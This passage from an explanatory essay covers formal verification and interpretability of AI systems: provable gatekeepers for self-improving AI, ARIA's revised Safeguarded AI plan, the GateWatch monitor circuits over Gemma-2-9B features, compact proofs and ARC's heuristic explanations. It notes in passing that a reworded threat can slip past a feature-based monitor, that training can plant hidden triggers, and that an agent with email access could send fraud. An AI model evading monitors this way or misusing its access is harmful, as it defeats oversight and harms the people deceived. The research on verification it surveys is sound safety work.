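A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the original proposals were narrower than this. One was for a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The rule "never make a sequence on this list" can be written as a formula, unlike "never make anything harmful", but it would not stop a pathogen that nobody had put on the list. Omohundro replied that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems so that proofs are possible.

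Omohundro's point also limits what follows from recent impossibility theorems. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that every sound verifier has limits that no amount of computing power can remove. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a similar theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents. These results concern what one verifier can do for all systems, so an engineer can still choose a system that the verifier can handle, such as a small circuit.

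In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers an AI that keeps proposing changes to itself and a gate that approves or rejects each one. Scrivens argues that if the gate is a classifier, and safe and unsafe changes look partly alike, it can keep the total risk low only by rejecting almost everything. In one calculation with a million proposals, the classifier could approve at most about 87 good changes, compared with about 500,000 for a sound verifier, which approves only changes it can prove safe.

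The verifier in this argument approves a change if it is too small to move the system from a known safe state to an unsafe one. In the larger of two experiments on the language model GPT-2, Scrivens had to estimate how strongly changes affect the system, so the guarantee there depends on those estimates. The verifier also needs a formal boundary between safe and unsafe, and nobody has one for harm in general.

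Agents could also learn their world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that a program can analyze formally and that the agent refines as it interacts with its environment. This could shrink the gap between model and world and make it easier to measure, though probably not in situations unlike any the agent has encountered.

Some advocates have also changed their plans. In 2024, ARIA, a British research funding agency, started a program to show that AI could work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The program's director, David Dalrymple, was the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so there was less reason to fund specialized ones. The program would instead build broader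 verification tools, and the leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect systems such as power grids.

Ammann, the program's current director, gives a further reason in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026: timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

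Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help much with models and specifications, and the new plan partly supports this view. Ammann writes that as the search for proofs scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. The program therefore also funds tools that help people write and audit them. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

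*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formal verification for the infrastructure around AI. For example, engineers could prove that an agent can operate only within approved systems, or that access rules strictly control what a process can read and write. These are properties of ordinary software, so a formula can state them completely, however complicated the agent is. But they don't cover what the agent does with its access. An agent with permission to send email can send a fraudulent message without breaking any access rule.

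## Circuits too large for people to read

A SAT solver can prove a property of a circuit that nobody understands, but it checks only the properties people specify. Suppose the alarm has a fourth input, a switch left over from testing, and also goes off whenever that switch and sensor *a* are both on. Two active sensors still set it off, so the original check passes, but anyone who reads the gates will notice the switch and wonder what it is for.

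An engineer can ask some questions about any circuit without understanding it. For example, a solver can determine, for each input bit, whether flipping it ever changes the output. This check would reveal the switch. In an image classifier with 784 input bits, though, most bits would probably affect the output for some input, so the check would reveal little about what the circuit does with them.

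### Are logic gate networks more readable?

Researchers who build logic gate networks often describe them as readable. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) calls the finished model a "clear, human-readable logical formula", and Suh and Jha write that people can interpret its decisions directly.

Supporters point, for example, to a network that learned to draw a checkerboard. Each cell of a grid repeatedly updates based on its neighbors, using a learned rule with only six gates, one of them redundant. A person can work through the whole rule and be sure they have accounted for everything it does. An explanation of an ordinary neural network trained for the same task would probably leave out some small numerical effects that might matter.

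Skeptics reply that the rule is readable because it is tiny. A circuit with millions of gates is no easier to read than a neural network with millions of weights, and people need a higher-level description of either. At one gate per line and 50 lines per page, the largest circuit that Kresse and colleagues checked would fill 18 pages, while the most accurate CIFAR-10 circuit described earlier would fill 1.2 million pages.

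Even the 18 pages would be hard to read. In a three-layer network, each output bit depends on at most eight input bits through seven gates, so a patient reader can turn it into a rule about, for example, age and occupation. But the largest circuits combine 300 such rules in a vote. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025) treats a similar model as interpretable because its output is a weighted sum of logical rules. Calling such a model interpretable seems fair when it has ten rules, but much less so when it has 300.

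People also find majority gates harder to reason about than AND and OR gates. This is part of the reason Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) leave majority gates out of their circuits in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*. They cite evidence that people check statements with "more than half" more slowly and less accurately than statements with "all" or "some".

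One clear advantage of gates is that a circuit diagram shows exactly which signals affect which others. But it doesn't show what an intermediate signal stands for, which a reader also needs to know.

### How much people can read

Nobody seems to have measured how well people understand trained circuits as the number of gates grows. The closest evidence comes from hardware reverse engineering, in which analysts recover a chip's gates and try to work out what they do. In *I see an IC* (2024), Walendy, Becker and colleagues gave 41 people small circuits with three switches and two outputs, and asked them to find switch settings that lit every bulb without triggering a danger sign.

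The study tested eye tracking and thinking aloud as research methods, so it did not vary circuit size systematically. Walendy and colleagues write that single gates are easy to grasp, but that understanding several together quickly becomes a major challenge. *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2021) describes five earlier experiments by Lee and Johnson-Laird, also with simple circuits, and cautions that their results may not carry over to chips with hundreds of thousands or millions of components.

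Trained circuits are probably harder to read than chips of the same size. Engineers build chips from adders, counters and other standard parts, which analysts can look for. *Towards Cognitive Obfuscation* (2019) points out that a list of gates no longer contains such high-level information, so analysts have to reconstruct it. A trained circuit may have no such parts to find, because gradient descent chose its gates only to reduce the error.

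### One function, many circuits

Circuits are harder to read because a function can have several natural circuits, as even the alarm does. We can replace the OR in g2 = *a* OR *b* with an XOR and get the same alarm. The two gates differ only when *a* and *b* are both on, and then g1 sets off the alarm anyway. After this change, the last gate can also be an XOR, even though that XOR made the original alarm faulty. A reader therefore can't tell whether a gate is correct without looking at the rest of the circuit. The sensors can also swap roles, so there are at least nine versions of the alarm with four gates.

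Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of very small neural networks. They found 56 formulas for XOR that use only AND, OR and negation and have at most three levels. They then trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and found 85 parts of it that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each part could be read as logic gates in 536 consistent ways on average, which gives about 45,500 explanations of the network.

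When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but no network had only one explanation of this kind.

A logic gate network avoids some of this ambiguity because its gates are known and don't have to be inferred from real-valued signals. It can still be unclear which gates are essential.

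### Why shrinking a circuit is hard

An obvious remedy is to simplify the circuit before reading it, but removing gates one at a time can stop too early. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in which the output is the XOR of six signals:

| Signal | Value |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | same as $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | both the same as $x_1$ |
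| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | both 1 when exactly one input is 1 |
| $v_6$ | always 0 |

Signals $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel each other, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$, so the output is $x_2$. Suppose a program has removed $v_4$, $v_5$ and $v_6$. The remaining three signals still give $x_2$, but removing any one of them changes the output, so the program stops. It would have to remove $v_2$ and $v_3$ together to reach $v_1$ alone, which also gives $x_2$.

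The program could also end up with $v_2$ and $v_4$. Their XOR is also $x_2$, and neither equals $x_2$ alone, so the program can't remove either one. A reader of this version would see $x_1$ used twice and might not notice that it has no effect.

To be sure it has found the smallest circuit, a program has to rule out every smaller one. For eight inputs and ten gates, there are about $10^{28}$ ways to choose the gates and their connections, and comparing each candidate with the original circuit is a SAT problem.

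Finding the shortest OR of ANDs for a function is a more limited problem, but exact methods for it also scale badly. Engineers often use a program called Espresso, which usually finds a short formula but can't guarantee the shortest. Ghoukasian and Kratsios used it to learn functions from incomplete truth tables. On their largest problems, Espresso did not finish within three hours when run on all the input bits at once. Their own method, which did finish, selects a few influential bits, runs Espresso on those, and repeats the process on the remaining errors.

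### GateWatch: readable rules over a language model's features

Another option is to keep the circuit tiny from the start and give it inputs that people can already interpret. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) does this for classifiers that monitor the language model Gemma-2-9B. The inputs come from sparse autoencoders, which are additional neural networks that turn the model's internal signals into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a short description.

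GateWatch turns each feature into bits that record whether it was active at the end of the text, anywhere in the text, or at least twice. For each task, such as detecting spam, it selects the most informative bits and builds circuits over them by searching for short formulas, training a logic gate network, or converting a weighted sum into gates and pruning them.

Formula search with a limit of five gates produced circuits that averaged 3.5 gates and 3.8 features. Their mean accuracy on 24 tasks was 80.49%. A classifier with access to 16,384 features reached 81.66%, and the best classifiers that used the model's raw signals reached 83.84%. Allowing ten gates instead of five raised the circuits' mean accuracy by only 0.28 percentage points.

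The small circuits had an advantage in this comparison because they could use the whole text and all 42 layers of the model, while the other classifiers used one layer at the last token (a word or piece of a word). When Spanioli and David limited the small circuits in the same way, their accuracy fell to 74.02%. Under that restriction, circuits without a gate limit averaged 6,157 gates and reached 79.17%, so keeping circuits small enough to read lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

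The results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Compared with the 16,384-feature classifier, the five-gate circuits did 2.57 points better when the answer depended on which ideas a text contained, and 5.58 points worse when it depended on how sentences or ideas related to each other. They scored 98.84% at recognizing AI-written text, but 98.8% of the test texts belonged to one class, so a circuit that always chose that class would have done about as well.

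### An exact rule about uncertain inputs

Checking circuits this small doesn't require a SAT solver. A circuit of five two-input gates has at most six separate inputs, so its truth table has at most 64 rows. GateWatch stores each rule as a 64-bit number, one bit per row. One rule is a single OR gate that sends a support ticket to human resources if either of two features is active, and to the IT department otherwise. Its truth table has four rows, which a person can check by eye.

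The table doesn't establish what the two features mean. The description of one is "instances of employment discrimination and related legal terms". Most tickets to a human resources department are presumably about more ordinary matters, so either the feature responds to something broader or the rule misses many tickets. The rule's accuracy was 72.7%.

Other descriptions are stranger. One circuit classifies whether a sentence answers a question, using five features that, according to their descriptions, concern technical processes, intellectual property, social activism, emergencies and punctuation. Spanioli and David warn that a program writes these descriptions and sometimes gets them wrong, so a person can misread an exact rule. They have not tested whether people understand the rules better than a list of the most important features in a weighted sum.

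The bits also depend on an unverified language model with about nine billion parameters. If someone rewords a threat so that the relevant feature stays inactive, the circuit receives a 0 and applies its rule correctly to the wrong bit. Rounding can change the bits too. When Spanioli and David ran the circuits in the software that serves the model, 14 of 7,014 predictions differed from those of a reference program. They attribute this to rounding in features close to their thresholds.

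With so few bits, many different texts give the circuit the same input. In an earlier experiment on detecting sadness in tweets, 95 percent of the examples had the same eight bits as some example with the opposite label, and no rule over those bits can classify both correctly. With 128 bits, the overlap fell to 0.2 percent, but a truth table for 128 bits has $2^{128}$ rows.

### Proofs that use an explanation

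Understanding what algorithm a trained network has learned, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, can also make a proof about the network shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on a very small transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It has one layer and about 8,300 parameters, and its task is to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

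The model uses a simple algorithm. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, so the largest dominates, and then it copies the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random starts and tried 102 methods of proving a lower bound on each model's accuracy. The table gives averages for four of these methods.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
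|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Use the way the model divides into parts | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Also use the learned algorithm | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same without one averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

There are 16.8 million possible inputs. The proof in the second row shows that if the model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must be right on the others built from the same numbers. This proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every input, and the accuracy it proves is less than five points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the proved accuracy by another 25 points.

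The shorter proofs are weaker because the explanation doesn't account for small numerical effects, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues simplified several of the model's weight matrices separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. In a deep model, such errors could grow with each layer.

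These proofs also guarantee less than the SAT checks described earlier. A proved accuracy of 95.31% allows almost 790,000 wrong answers and doesn't show which inputs they occur on. Running a model this small on every input is feasible and gives the exact accuracy, so the experiment is a test of the method.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source, and cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. A more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof, so compact proofs could help researchers choose among the thousands of interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found for one network.

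### Proving that a part stands in for the whole

Interpretability researchers often look for a small part of a neural network that accounts for some behavior, which they also call a circuit. They usually run this part on sample inputs to check that its output is about the same as the whole network's. Hadad and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove this for every input close to the samples.

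The method resembles a miter. The whole network and the part receive the same image, and the verifier tries to prove that their scores for the correct class differ by no more than a set amount. The program removes neurons or image filters one at a time and keeps each removal only if the proof succeeds.

The table compares this with the usual method, which tests each removal only on the samples, here three images per part. The "still agree" column gives the share of parts found by sampling that also agree with the network on all nearby images.

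| Data | Network | Kept with sampling | Still agree | Kept with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

Every part found with proofs agrees with its network on all nearby images, because the program rejects any removal it can't prove safe. These parts are only slightly larger than those found by sampling, so the main drawback of proofs is that they take longer than sampling, which takes less than a second.

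Removing components one at a time can stop too early here as well. It did in the XOR example because adding a component can break a part that works, as when $v_2$ joins $v_1$. Hadad and colleagues proved that under certain conditions adding a component can't break a working part. One condition is that the proof also covers the different values the removed components could take. Under these conditions, the program ends with a part from which no group of components can be removed, though a different part might be smaller.

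The proofs cover only images close to the three samples. They are also not bit-exact, because α,β-CROWN assumes exact arithmetic. On MNIST, about half of the neurons remain, and someone still has to work out what those neurons do.

### Explanations that are not proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, funded the work of Gross and colleagues but does not expect proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that don't affect its behavior. Proving that no hidden pattern exists is often very hard.

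ARC proposes using heuristic explanations instead. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess, based on the assumption that there is no pattern unless someone has pointed one out. For example, one can estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as random, and revise the estimate if someone later finds a pattern. For the model that picks the largest of four numbers, a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved lower bounds were.

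ARC measures how good an explanation is by adding, in bits, the amount of detail in the explanation and how surprising the behavior remains once we know the explanation. ARC's example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs that looks random but outputs 1 on all 256 input combinations.

| What the explanation points out | Detail | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
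| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates in the two halves | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. Knowing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs 1 on three quarters of random inputs, reduces the total to $256 \times \log_2(4/3)$, or 106.25 bits. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other. A small example is (*a* AND *b*) OR (NOT *a* OR NOT *b*), which is 1 for all values of *a* and *b*.

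A SAT solver could quickly prove that the circuit never outputs 0, and a perfect minimizer would replace the circuit with a constant 1. Neither result would show that the output is always 1 because the circuit's two halves are opposites.

In this example, the best explanation is also a proof, but most heuristic explanations would not be proofs. An estimate that treats part of a network as random could miss a rare failure, such as the faulty alarm staying silent when all three sensors are on. ARC hopes to make the estimates reliable by searching thoroughly for patterns. It expects to have to build the explanation while the model is training, so that the explanation also accounts for any hidden trigger that training introduces.
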